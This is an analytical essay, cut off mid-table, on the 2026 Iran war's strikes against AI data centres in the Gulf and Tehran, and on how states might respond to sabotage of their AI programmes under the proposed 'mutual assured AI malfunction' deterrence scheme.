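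Their preparations suggest otherwise. According to MEI, the American build-up that began in early February was the largest in the region since the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it included extra Patriot and THAAD air-defence systems. Governments do not usually send so many interceptors to meet a symbolic salvo. Iran had also shown Israel little restraint in June 2025, when its missiles killed about 30 people there, yet Israel attacked again eight months later. If Iran's restraint were the only thing that invited attack, Israel should have been more reluctant than the United States.

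Iran's weakness explains the timing better. Israel had destroyed many of its air defences and badly damaged Hezbollah, and Iran's ally in Syria, Bashar al-Assad, had fallen in December 2024. In December 2025 a collapsing currency set off mass protests, which the government put down by killing thousands of people. Students were protesting again days before the attack. Donald Trump and Benjamin Netanyahu urged Iranians to overthrow their government, and American and Israeli aircraft bombed the forces that suppress protests. MEI thinks the two leaders probably saw the unrest as a tipping point.

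The nuclear dispute helps explain why they wanted to attack Iran at all. Inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium since the bombing of June 2025. But the dispute was more than 20 years old, so it cannot by itself explain why the attack came in February 2026. Destroying nuclear sites also did not require killing Ali Khamenei or calling for an uprising. Pentagon officials reportedly told Congress that Iran had not been planning to strike American forces, which weakens the claim that an imminent threat forced the decision.

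These explanations overlap, because Iran's weakness was probably one reason for its restraint. An American planner could have taken the strike on Al Udeid as a sign that Iran wanted peace or that it could not sustain a war, and either reading would have made an attack look less risky. No public record shows that anyone in Washington or Jerusalem reasoned this way. Most likely, the nuclear dispute gave Iran's enemies a long-standing motive and Iran's weakness gave them an opportunity, while its earlier restraint may have led them to expect less harm from retaliation.

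Iran also no longer had a reason to stage a harmless reply, because attackers who wanted regime change were unlikely to stop after one. Iran struck airports in Bahrain, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, and on 3 March moved to close the Strait of Hormuz. MEI regards this as Iran's consistent strategy of spreading the harm to its neighbours so that they will press Washington to stop. Iran's strikes on American bases in 2020 and 2025 do not fit that description well, because they were brief and Iran gave warning. Iran seems more likely to have changed its method when its leaders thought they were fighting to survive.

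### Where the conflict stood in late 2026

After the first truces failed, the exchanges between Iran and the United States grew and then shrank. On 26 June six American aircraft attacked four targets, according to Shalvey's *US conducts additional strikes against multiple Iranian targets* (2026). By July American forces were hitting 90 targets in a night. After the August lull they resumed by striking two missile launchers on Larak, and some of the missiles Iran fired in reply got past the defences in Jordan, according to sources in ABC News' *US launches first strikes since July, Tehran responds with attacks* (2026).

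That week Hopper (2026), in *The Iran War’s Costly Cycle of Retaliation*, warned that Washington might have to strike again "merely to prove the credibility of the previous strike". He opposes the war and wrote for an antiwar site, but events over the next few days supported his warning. On 8 September the United States said it had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers after Iran tried to hit an American warship (ABC News, *US forces destroyed 5 Iranian oil tankers, CENTCOM says*, 2026).

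The strikes continued through the autumn but did not keep growing. In early November American forces attacked air-defence missiles on Qeshm island in what Washington called "defensive" strikes, and Iran said it had shot down an American drone, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran, US far from deal to end war*. On 29 November the Americans reported destroying a single unmanned boat that was trying to lay mines.

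The strikes became smaller partly because Washington had found another way to hurt Iran. By 3 December its naval blockade had turned back 163 commercial vessels, and Trump boasted that it was working "without even using major force", according to CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*. Because this economic pressure continued, a count of bombs understates how hard the two sides were still fighting.

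Deaths continued, with a drone attack in Kuwait killing two Italian contractors on 26 November. Iran denied responsibility and suggested that someone had staged the attack to discredit it, according to ABC News' *CENTCOM claims strike on Iranian minelaying drone* (2026). True or not, the denial gave Iran's enemies less reason to treat the deaths as an open challenge.

Iran also did not claim to have shot down an American F-16 that crashed in the strait on 4 December. US Central Command said two days later that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake, and Iran's foreign ministry spokesman mockingly said the credit belonged to the Americans. In June 2025 Iranian media had falsely claimed for weeks that Iran had shot down F-35s, but mocking a real American mistake may have served Iran better than inventing a success.

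By 7 December the talks were still stalled, according to ABC News' *Ball in America's court, Araghchi says amid stalled peace talks* (2026). British maritime authorities had logged six incidents involving tankers in three days and classed five as attacks. Iran would not discuss its nuclear programme until its terms for Hormuz were met. Its army chief said that closing the strait was exposing the enemy's desperation, while Trump said the United States was "kicking the hell out of Iran". Both were telling people at home that the current level of fighting was winning the war, so neither had an obvious reason to escalate or stop.

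## What happened when AI computing sites were hit in 2026?

On the second day of the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Five weeks later, an airstrike wrecked the computing centre behind Iran's national AI platform. These are the closest cases so far to an attack on a country's AI infrastructure, meaning the data centres, chips, power supply and networks used to train and run AI models.

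### Amazon's data centres, 1 March

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations. A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, the same morning. According to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, these were the first physical attacks on the public cloud.

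AWS divides each region into "availability zones" so that if one fails, the others can keep running. The drones knocked out two of the three zones in its UAE region for more than 24 hours, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Banking, payment and ride-hailing services failed across the Gulf, and AWS later waived a month of fees.

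At first AWS admitted only that "objects" had struck its infrastructure. It confirmed that they were drones nearly 36 hours after its first report of trouble, The Stack noted. Its statement, quoted in The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026), listed structural damage, lost power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. The Pentagon took much longer, 18 days, to acknowledge the ruined dome at Al Udeid. A cloud company's customers notice at once when its services stop, but they can learn little from an outage about how many machines are beyond repair.

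RUSI's analysts think Iran very probably hit the two UAE sites on purpose. They suggest three motives, which could all have applied:

- to make it costly for Gulf states to side with Washington, by damaging their reputation as a safe place to invest
- to disrupt services that the American or Israeli armed forces might be using, or learn something about them
- to bring the war home to ordinary people

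The Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, according to an Iranian news agency quoted in *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The American military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, but it did not disclose whether the attacks had affected that system. RUSI doubts that Iran knew what was running on those particular machines.

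The strikes do not look like face-saving retaliation. Iran's supreme leader had been dead for a day, and there is no sign that Iran gave notice or tried to limit the damage. Data centres are also poor targets for a harmless strike. Al Udeid air base had Patriot batteries and a garrison that could leave, but commercial data centres are "large, relatively fragile and lack dedicated air defenses", according to the researcher Dennis Murphy, quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026).

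### Eighteen companies and two claims

On 31 March the Guards threatened the facilities of 18 companies, which they accused of supplying targeting data for the assassination of Iranians. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) lists all 18, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and the Emirati AI company G42, as well as less obvious targets such as JP Morgan and Tesla. Amazon is not on the list, even though Iran had already hit it.

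Two days later the Guards announced that they had destroyed Amazon's cloud centre in Bahrain. They called this their first action against "espionage" firms in retaliation for the assassinations, according to *Iran says attacks Oracle data center; Dubai authorities deny*, a Xinhua report in The Star. Later that day they said they had also hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, carried a warning that American companies would "be punished much more severely" if attacks on Iran continued.

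This partly followed the usual course of a staged exchange. The Guards made a vow, claimed to have struck back, announced the damage and set a condition for further attacks. But they did not say they had finished, and with a war going on, nobody would have expected the matter to end there.

Bahrain's interior ministry posted on 1 April that firefighters were putting out a fire at "a facility of a company" after an Iranian attack, and it posted a similar message on 5 April. Neither post named the company, and w.media could not tell whether they referred to the same place (*Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE*, 2026). The first post fits the claim about Amazon reasonably well, but it does not confirm that Iran destroyed the site.

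### Did Iran hit Oracle in Dubai?

Dubai's government answered the Oracle claim on 2 April with a post headed "Fake News Alert", which Hit 96.7's *Dubai rejects claims of Iranian attack on data centre* (2026) reproduces. The government rejected reports that the Guards had launched or even attempted an attack in Dubai, according to Ata and Hotilin's *Dubai denies reports of an IRGC 'attack' on an Oracle data centre*.

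On Saturday 4 April the same office confirmed "a minor incident" in which debris from an aerial interception fell on the front of the Oracle building in Dubai Internet City, a business district, and injured nobody (Gulf Today's *Dubai says no injuries from debris falling on Oracle building facade* (2026)).

It is tempting to treat the second statement as a confession that the first was false. But it came two days after Iran's claim, and Dubai reported debris on another building, in the Marina area, on the same Saturday. There are at least three ways to fit the statements together:

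1. Nothing hit Oracle on 2 April, and the debris came from a later attack. Iran's claim was then false when it was made, and both of Dubai's statements were true.
2. Iran fired at Oracle on 2 April, the defenders shot the weapon down, and Dubai took two days to mention the debris. Iran had then exaggerated a failed attack, and Dubai was wrong to deny that there had been one.
3. Iran really did damage a data centre, and Dubai covered it up.

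The dates favour the first explanation, though it requires a coincidence, since part of an intercepted weapon landed on Oracle's building in Dubai two days after Iran claimed to have hit Oracle. The coincidence is smaller if Iran announced the hit early and was aiming at the building on the Saturday. The third explanation is the hardest to believe, because a serious hit would probably have cut off Oracle's customers, as the March strikes cut off Amazon's. Debris on the outside of a building is also much less serious than wrecked servers, and the building may not be the data centre that Iran meant.

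Both governments could use the debris to their advantage. Iran could tell its people that something had struck Oracle, and Dubai could tell investors that its defences had worked. Dubai would have been in a stronger position if it had first said "No data centre has been damaged" instead of "fake news", because the narrower statement would have held up better over the weekend.

### The strike on Sharif University

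Early on Monday 6 April, an airstrike hit the Information and Communication Technology Center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Iranians and foreigners often compare the university to MIT. No casualties were reported, since classes had moved online.

According to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, the centre's machines were the core of Iran's national AI platform and the main hub for the country's AI services, supporting thousands of connected systems and research projects. The government unveiled the platform in early 2025, a few months after a vice president announced that the government had brought every domestic AI project into the same system, though "every" is probably an exaggeration. Pooling equipment makes sense for a country that cannot freely buy chips, but it also allows one bomb to do a lot of damage.

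Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said its researchers had spent two years training AI models in Persian and that the university served hundreds of companies (Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning*). In an open letter to foreign university presidents, he wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and "extensive research data accumulated over decades" (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Tasnim reported damage to the centre's graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. A student who worked there told Hearst that most of the equipment was gone (*How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, 2026). An economics professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026).

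These accounts agree that the loss was severe, but they all come from people at the university or from Iranian media. Tajrishi's letter gives no number of servers or processors, so it is hard to say how much computing power Iran lost. He had sounded calmer in a video filmed at the scene on the day of the attack, when he said that the enemy had hit one building and damaged the structure. He may have wanted to reassure Iranians and alarm foreigners, or he may have learned more by the time he wrote the letter.

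Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike or gave an official reason for it, according to a New York Times report carried in The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*. A week earlier, however, Israel had publicly explained an attack on Imam Hossein University, which the Guards run, by alleging that the campus was a site for advanced weapons research (Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026)).

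Tajrishi said the site was attacked because the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology". That is possible, but there is somewhat more evidence that the target was drone research. A student newsletter at another Tehran university suggested that the attacked parts of the campus had housed such research. Ramezani (2026), in *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, adds that the bombing also destroyed Sharif's Shahid Rezaei Research Institute, which the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to drones. This would fit Israel's earlier statement that it would attack military facilities inside universities.

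It is unclear why the computing centre was hit as well. Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity specialist at a digital rights group, thought that Sharif probably had a military role, but he added that in Iran "everything has a dual-use function". The student who worked at the centre insisted that it had none. Without a statement from whoever bombed it, outsiders can't tell whether they meant to set back Iran's AI or regarded the servers as part of a drone programme.

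When Israel kept silent about its strike near Isfahan in April 2024, Iran could pretend that little had happened. Silence did not have the same effect this time, because reporters were walking through the rubble within hours and Iranian officials immediately blamed both enemies.

### Two threats against one building site

Iran threatened Stargate UAE, an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, twice that week for different reasons, and some reports treated the two threats as one. G42 is building the cluster of data centres for OpenAI and its partners. The site had no working computers in April. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, with the first 200 megawatts due by the end of 2026.

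| Date (2026) | Who spoke | Stated reason | Target | Known result before the truce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 March | Revolutionary Guards | Companies' alleged help with assassinations | 18 companies | Claimed hits on Amazon and Oracle |
| 3 April | Armed forces spokesman | A future American attack on power plants | Stargate UAE, other energy and technology sites | No strike on Stargate |
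| 6 April | Tasnim | The strike on Sharif | Stargate UAE | No strike on Stargate |

Ebrahim Zolfaghari, spokesman for Iran's central military command, made the threat of 3 April. Donald Trump had been threatening to bomb Iranian power plants. Zolfaghari said in a video that if Trump did so, energy and technology sites in the region with American shareholders would face "complete and utter annihilation". The video then showed satellite pictures of the Stargate site, captioned with a boast that nothing stayed hidden from Iran, even if Google hid it. Zolfaghari was trying to deter an attack, three days before Sharif was bombed.

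After the bombing, Tasnim called the Abu Dhabi campus a strategic target "within range of Iranian missiles" and argued that Iran would be legally justified in striking it because Iran had lost AI facilities of its own, according to Financial News' *Iran Warns UAE-Based US AI Center Is "Within Range"* (2026). NewsX's *Abu Dhabi on target again* describes this argument as a claimed right to strike back "in kind", then cites Zolfaghari's video as if it made the same threat.

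Zolfaghari, a uniformed officer, promised that something would happen. Tasnim, which is not the government, said only that it could happen and would be lawful. Tasnim's wording let Iranians imagine a fitting revenge without committing anyone to carry it out, and it was closer to bluster, which Weiss and Dafoe's Chinese respondents forgave more easily than a broken threat.

Even Zolfaghari's condition was less strict than it sounded. On the day of the Sharif strike, a correspondent in Tehran was already reporting attacks on power plants, according to Al Jazeera's *Iran's top university bombed as US, Israel intensify attacks; 34 killed* (2026). Iran did not hit Stargate in response, and it could still say that its condition referred to the much larger bombing Trump was threatening, which the truce prevented.

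### What Iran did about Sharif

The demand for revenge was real, and it led at least one prominent academic to reverse his public position. In late March, after earlier attacks on Iranian campuses, the Guards declared Israeli and American universities in the region legitimate targets "until two universities are struck in retaliation", as Ramezani quotes them. Naming a number gave the revenge a stopping point in advance, much as the 14 missiles fired at Al Udeid did. The president of Tehran University, Mohammad Hossein Omid, wrote on behalf of 15 university heads to ask the Guards not to strike universities. Hardline media criticised him so fiercely that by 7 April he was calling for retaliation in kind.

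Officials promised a response to the Sharif strike without saying what it would be. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, vowed that "the aggressors will witness our might", and Tajrishi said that Iran's forces would provide "the necessary response on the ground" (The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026)). A foreign ministry spokesman threatened similar attacks in the region, but he was talking about Iranian infrastructure in general.

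The truce took effect early on Wednesday 8 April, about two days after the bombing of Sharif. There is no sign that Iran hit a computing site in reply, or that it described any other strike as revenge for the university. It was still launching attacks that it could have linked to Sharif. The last operation it announced, its "100th wave", had supposedly hit 25 targets, 13 of them energy complexes. The Guards dedicated it to the late supreme leader, and CGTN's *Iran's IRGC confirms 100th wave of strikes under 'Operation True Promise 4'* (2026) mentions neither Sharif nor data centres. The energy targets look more like a response to Israel's attack on Iran's largest petrochemical complex, on the same day as the Sharif strike.

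No delayed reply followed that spring either. On 7 June, hours after Israel bombed Beirut, Iran launched its first missile attack on Israel since the truce (PBS News' *Israel says Iran launched missiles in first bombardment since fragile ceasefire* (2026)). In late June, DW described Abu Dhabi as still developing Stargate.

After the strike on Sharif, Iranians were offered statements and symbolic gestures instead of a counterattack. The first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, played down the loss, writing that Iran's knowledge was "not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs". Tajrishi's claim that the enemy feared Iranian AI made the bombing seem like recognition of Iran's abilities. A mathematics professor taught an online class from inside a bombed building, and the authorities put up placards nearby reading "Trump's help has arrived", a reference to repeated claims by Trump and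 Benjamin Netanyahu that they wanted to help Iranians overthrow their government.

Fars, another agency linked to the Guards, accused the Iranian dissident Ali Sharifi Zarchi of leaking the centre's coordinates, but gave no evidence. Sharifi Zarchi, who used to teach at Sharif, pointed out that the building was marked on Google Maps.

All of this gave people something to feel other than humiliation, without requiring a missile launch. It may have worked for a while, since critics of the government were as angry about the bombing as its supporters. One opposition activist complained that attacks on universities were giving the regime "a propaganda lifeline". But some students circulated a letter that condemned the attackers and also blamed Iran's rulers for leading the country toward conflict with them.

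Iran's failure to avenge Sharif isn't evidence of restraint. Two days was little time to respond, and the attack on the university came amid much worse news. Iran's health ministry had counted 2,076 dead by then. On the day of the strike alone, bombs killed at least 34 people, and Iran confirmed the death of the Guards' intelligence chief. Iran's leaders already had plenty of other reasons to fire, and a truce to negotiate if they wanted to stop. It is therefore hard to infer from their actions that week what they thought about the loss of their AI platform.

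### Banks, Persian models and an empty campus

The sites were also far from the forefront of AI development. Amazon's hosted banking services and apps, Sharif's centre trained Persian-language models on whatever equipment Iran could get under sanctions, and Stargate was still under construction. A government might find it much harder to leave unanswered an attack on a site training one of the world's most capable models, because it might regard that site as the basis of its future power.

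Iran had less at stake. Sanctions and isolation had severely limited its AI ambitions, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). The report concludes that AI made Iran's hackers and propagandists faster, but that Iran's resilience in the war did not depend on having the most advanced systems. Much of the AI use it describes relied on foreign tools such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which kept running regardless of what happened in Tehran.

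Data centres remained targets after the April truce. By late summer, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five in the Gulf region, Egypt Independent reported. One was Amazon's site in Bahrain, which Iranian missiles had hit again. Satellite images showed extensive damage there.

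## Could a state whose AI programme was struck answer symbolically?

The computing sites attacked in 2026 were far from the forefront of AI, but three American writers have proposed that governments openly threaten to sabotage a rival's most advanced projects.

### A threat to sabotage

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. The three argue that a state with sole control of it might develop weapons that could overcome its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not rely on that state's promises, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have good reason not to seek such control.

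*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. The term is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate. The sabotage could escalate from covert interference with a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. The main aim is to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next.

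MAIM threatens to disable a project before anyone has attacked, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, therefore tell critics that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation". Yet TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presents the proposal, urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". These statements are consistent if the project itself counts as the provocation, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war.

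A government that bombed a data centre for this reason would believe it was responding to aggression, while the government that owned the data centre would believe the attack was unprovoked. Both would then have something to avenge, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's symbolic response to that campaign in June 2025 ended one exchange but not the nuclear dispute.

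### Would anyone carry it out?

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States leading in AI and China as the saboteur. He puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence at 70%. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months. If it did, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

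The same figures imply a chance of about 17% (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China does serious damage and the United States does not back down. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but together the two outcomes come to 42%, and in both an American president would have to explain to the public how he would respond to the attack.

Other critics doubt that the threat is credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure when the other had reached the dangerous point, so each would watch the other with near-paranoia. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also concludes that the scheme is unlikely to be effective or stable.

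Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take a middle position in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think either might take the risk if the other's AI was plainly improving itself very quickly.

In an earlier paper, *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) pointed out that AI projects may become well protected against cyberattacks and covert sabotage. States would then have to rely on threatening missile strikes, and a government might fire at a data centre that it wrongly believed was training the most advanced model. They also note that MAIM works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that early, mild attacks can themselves show a rival that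 it has crossed a line. But leaders who had never heard of the line might see only an attack on their country.

### The missing way out

Most of this literature is about preventing the first strike. The responses it covers for the struck state are usually hitting back hard or giving in. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, suggest that the United States could commit itself in advance to "massive retaliation", though they call this risky. They also warn that the public may see negotiating under threat as weak and as "giving in to blackmail". Mazarr wants countries to pledge not to attack each other's AI, and to keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

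Hendrycks and Khoja describe how an attacker could start with mild measures and work up to severe ones, but they don't explain how a struck government could respond in a way that satisfied its own people and let the exchange end. Neither do Mazarr or Wildeford and Delaney. A promise of massive retaliation would make such a response harder, because a leader who then ordered a small strike would face an audience cost for breaking the promise. Mazarr's "wide range of tools" leaves more freedom to choose a small response.

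Delaney comes closest to describing a face-saving exit when he remarks that the United States could give in without appearing to, by saying that it was holding back because of "its own safety worries". This excuse is promising because Chinese survey respondents were kinder to leaders who explained a concession than to those who yielded to American threats. A government that cited safety would be giving its own reason, and one that many AI researchers already find convincing. The excuse would be much harder to believe just after live television had shown a data centre burning, so it would work best if the attack was secret or had not yet happened.

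### What a struck state could do

A government whose AI programme had been attacked could respond in several ways. No government has yet faced this choice over a leading AI programme, so the ratings here are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Response | Visibility at home | Harm abroad | Clarity of message | Room to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public accusation | High | None | High, if the evidence is good | Wide at first |
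| Economic or legal measures | Medium | Low to very high | Medium | Wide |
| Military exercise | High | Low | Medium | Wide |
| Unveiling a strong model | High | None directly | Low | Depends on the rival's fears |
| Openly releasing a strong model | High | Hard to predict | Low | Wide, but the release is permanent |
| Limited cyber operation | Low, unless announced | Uncertain | Low | Medium |
| Strike on an emptied military site | High | Low, if the warning works | High | Medium |
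| Strike in kind on a data centre | High | High | Disputed | Narrow |

**A public accusation** is risky even though it harms nobody, because it gives the public someone to blame. People who had thought the damage was an accident might start asking for revenge. India avoided this after the Red Fort explosion by not formally accusing Pakistan. A government should therefore decide what it will do next before it names the attacker.

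**Economic measures** suit a contest over AI because sanctions can satisfy some voters who expected force. Freezing a few bank accounts would do little harm, but Hendrycks and Khoja observe that the supply chains for the best AI hardware are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. Cutting off a rival's chips could set it back further than bombing one of its data centres, and the rival might then see the sanctions as a second round of sabotage. Small sanctions might go unnoticed, since China and the United States already restrict each other's technology. Criminal charges against named officials are easier to connect with the attack and do almost no damage to the rival's AI.

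A military exercise is an impressive display, but where it is held can change its meaning. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan. If China responded to sabotage with an exercise around the island, as it has to political visits, the US government might think China was preparing to cut off the chip supply. The same exercise elsewhere off the Chinese coast would be much less alarming.

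**Unveiling a strong model** would be the AI equivalent of Huawei's phone. It would let a government tell its people that the attack had failed, but it would also show the attacker that the programme was still dangerous. A rival that had attacked because it feared the programme might then attack again, and might even use missiles if the model seemed capable of designing its successor.

**Releasing the model openly**, so that anyone can download and run it, could be more reassuring in one respect, because the rival gets the model too and the gap between the two countries' AI narrows. As Delaney explains, a rival has more to fear from that gap than from how advanced either country's AI is. The government can also present the release at home as a gift from a country too strong to need secrets. But criminals and terrorists get the model too, and nobody can take it back, so a government would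 be unwise to release a dangerous model to save face.

**A limited cyber operation** saves little face because the public cannot see it. A secret operation may still satisfy a few generals who know about it, but announcing it puts the rival's leaders under pressure to respond. Such an operation is also hard to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even capable states seem to have trouble using cyberattacks to do damage that is both severe and precisely targeted. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

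**A strike on an emptied military site** was Iran's response against American bases in 2020 and 2025. It is visible, governments know how to interpret it, and a warning can keep people away. But the bases were in third countries. Firing a missile at the territory of a nuclear-armed state is much more dangerous, even if the target is an empty runway, because the defenders have minutes to decide what it is carrying. India and Pakistan have hit each other's bases without a nuclear war, but their exchange in May 2025 escalated for three days before it stopped.

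**A strike in kind**, on the rival's data centre, may look to the rival like an attempt to win the AI contest by force, even though answering like with like seems to send the clearest message. If the data centre had no air defences, the retaliating state could not count on interceptors to limit the damage. If the rival's computing is spread over hundreds of sites, destroying one might barely affect its progress and could still kill its engineers. The strike would then fail as a gesture and do little to improve the retaliating state's position.

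### When the site is secret

In the earlier exchanges, the public nearly always knew about the first attack, so its leaders had to respond in some way. But people cannot demand revenge for the loss of an AI laboratory they have never heard of. Israel's attack on a Syrian reactor in 2007 is the best precedent for a government that wants to use secrecy to limit public pressure for retaliation.

On 6 September 2007, Israeli jets destroyed a nearly complete nuclear reactor at Al Kibar, in eastern Syria. Syria had built it in secret with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush preferred diplomacy. Israeli officials expected that if they said nothing about the strike, Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could pretend that little had happened and would feel less pressure to retaliate.

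Israel's military censor kept the country's press from reporting the details. Syria announced that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions without causing damage. A few weeks later Assad told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building. He said Syria had a right to retaliate, but that this didn't have to mean a missile for a missile. Syria cleared away the ruins, put up another building on the site and did not strike back.

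Parts of the secret soon leaked. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the opposition, said on television within two weeks that he had backed the operation, and American newspapers reported that the target was nuclear. The US government published its evidence in April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, and by then Assad was under little pressure to respond. Israel did not officially admit the strike until March 2018.

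A government with a secret AI programme could copy Syria by blaming an electrical fire. It could also claim that a model had failed in training, since sabotage can look like a technical fault. But Syria had two reasons for silence that might not apply to AI. It had hidden the reactor from international inspectors, so complaining loudly would have drawn attention to its own breach. It was also much weaker than Israel. China and the United States are far more evenly matched, and no treaty forbids them from training a powerful model in secret.

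Syria is not known to have tried to replace the reactor, so Israel had no reason to bomb again. An AI programme, however, could restart as soon as its owner found more chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a stable balance based on threats of sabotage requires each side to see enough of what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that MAIM is weak on this point. Secrecy could thus help a government stay calm after an attack while making its rival more nervous.

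The home audience for a secret attack is also unusual, because it might consist of a few dozen ministers, officers and scientists. They could remove a leader, and launch footage would not impress them because they would know exactly how much the country had lost. They are likely to care more about whether the programme can recover.

### Private owners, allies and unknown attackers

Private companies own most of the leading AI projects outside China, and they may disclose an attack before a government has decided what to say about it. Outages can also reveal an attack, as Amazon's did in March 2026, and a listed company may have to tell its shareholders what it has lost. The government therefore has less control over claims about the damage than it would after an attack on an air base.

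Private ownership also has an advantage, because a president can call the sabotage of a company's computers a crime and respond with criminal charges, which would be a strange response to the bombing of an army barracks. Treating the sabotage as a crime would be less convincing if the company's models were running the army's planning software, or if its engineers had died.

It is unclear what companies can expect from their governments. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would do most to protect AI. The respondents' top priority was a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets, which suggests they did not think a good one existed. The lack of a strategy may tempt attackers, but it also lets a president choose a small response without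 breaking a specific promise.

If the data centre is in an allied country, two governments have been attacked. The host has lost a building and perhaps some of its citizens, and the country whose company owned the machines has lost computing power. The owner's government may find restraint easier if the dead are foreigners, as Iran did after Pakistan's strike in January 2024. But it would then have to explain to its ally why those deaths did not deserve a response. Declaring the matter concluded would also require both governments' agreement, or at least their silence.

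The host state may care most about its reputation with investors. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* that Iran attacked Amazon's sites to create hesitation about the Emirates' AI plans, and that it failed. A host that agrees can point to continuing construction and say that the attacker achieved nothing. This response requires no military strike, but it depends on the investors staying.

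Symbolic retaliation also requires someone to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney expect attacks by advanced AI to be hard to trace, because the AI could imitate another country's methods. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage works even when nobody can identify the saboteur, since a state may avoid a project that someone is likely to disrupt. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence can fail when attacks can't be confidently attributed, because aggressors are deterred only if they think they might be caught. Both arguments may be right, since the first is about deterring AI projects and the second is about deterring sabotage. In that case, states would be tempted to attack AI projects anonymously, and those attacks would be hard to punish.

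Uncertainty about who attacked can still help a government that wants to avoid a fight, because it can order a long investigation and let the anger fade. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) suggests that deniability may slow escalation when states fight through proxies, but it also warns that AI-generated disinformation could make a crisis harder to manage. A fake recording of a foreign general taking credit for the attack could end the investigation early. The government might then carry out a careful, limited strike on a country that had done nothing, giving that country a reason to retaliate.

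### Pride and position

A serious objection to any symbolic response is that it would restore the government's standing at home but could leave its rival ahead in AI. When Iran fired at Al Udeid, its contest with the United States did not depend on which of them recovered faster from the last strike. A race for superintelligence might. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that China and the United States may be only months apart, but they think that a country whose AI began to do its own research could pull far ahead. If so, a six-month delay could make the leader lose the race.

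Leaders who believed this could instead rebuild in secret, or hit the rival's computing sites to slow it down by the same amount. The earlier example of the invented president can show when hitting the sites becomes attractive. For him, a symbolic strike scored 5 and a heavy strike scored 12, on a scale where lower was better and a war counted as 20. Suppose that the first attack has hit his country's AI programme, and that losing the AI contest would add a further harm, L.

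| Computing | Chance of losing after a gesture | Chance of losing after a strike in kind | The strike in kind is better if L is above |
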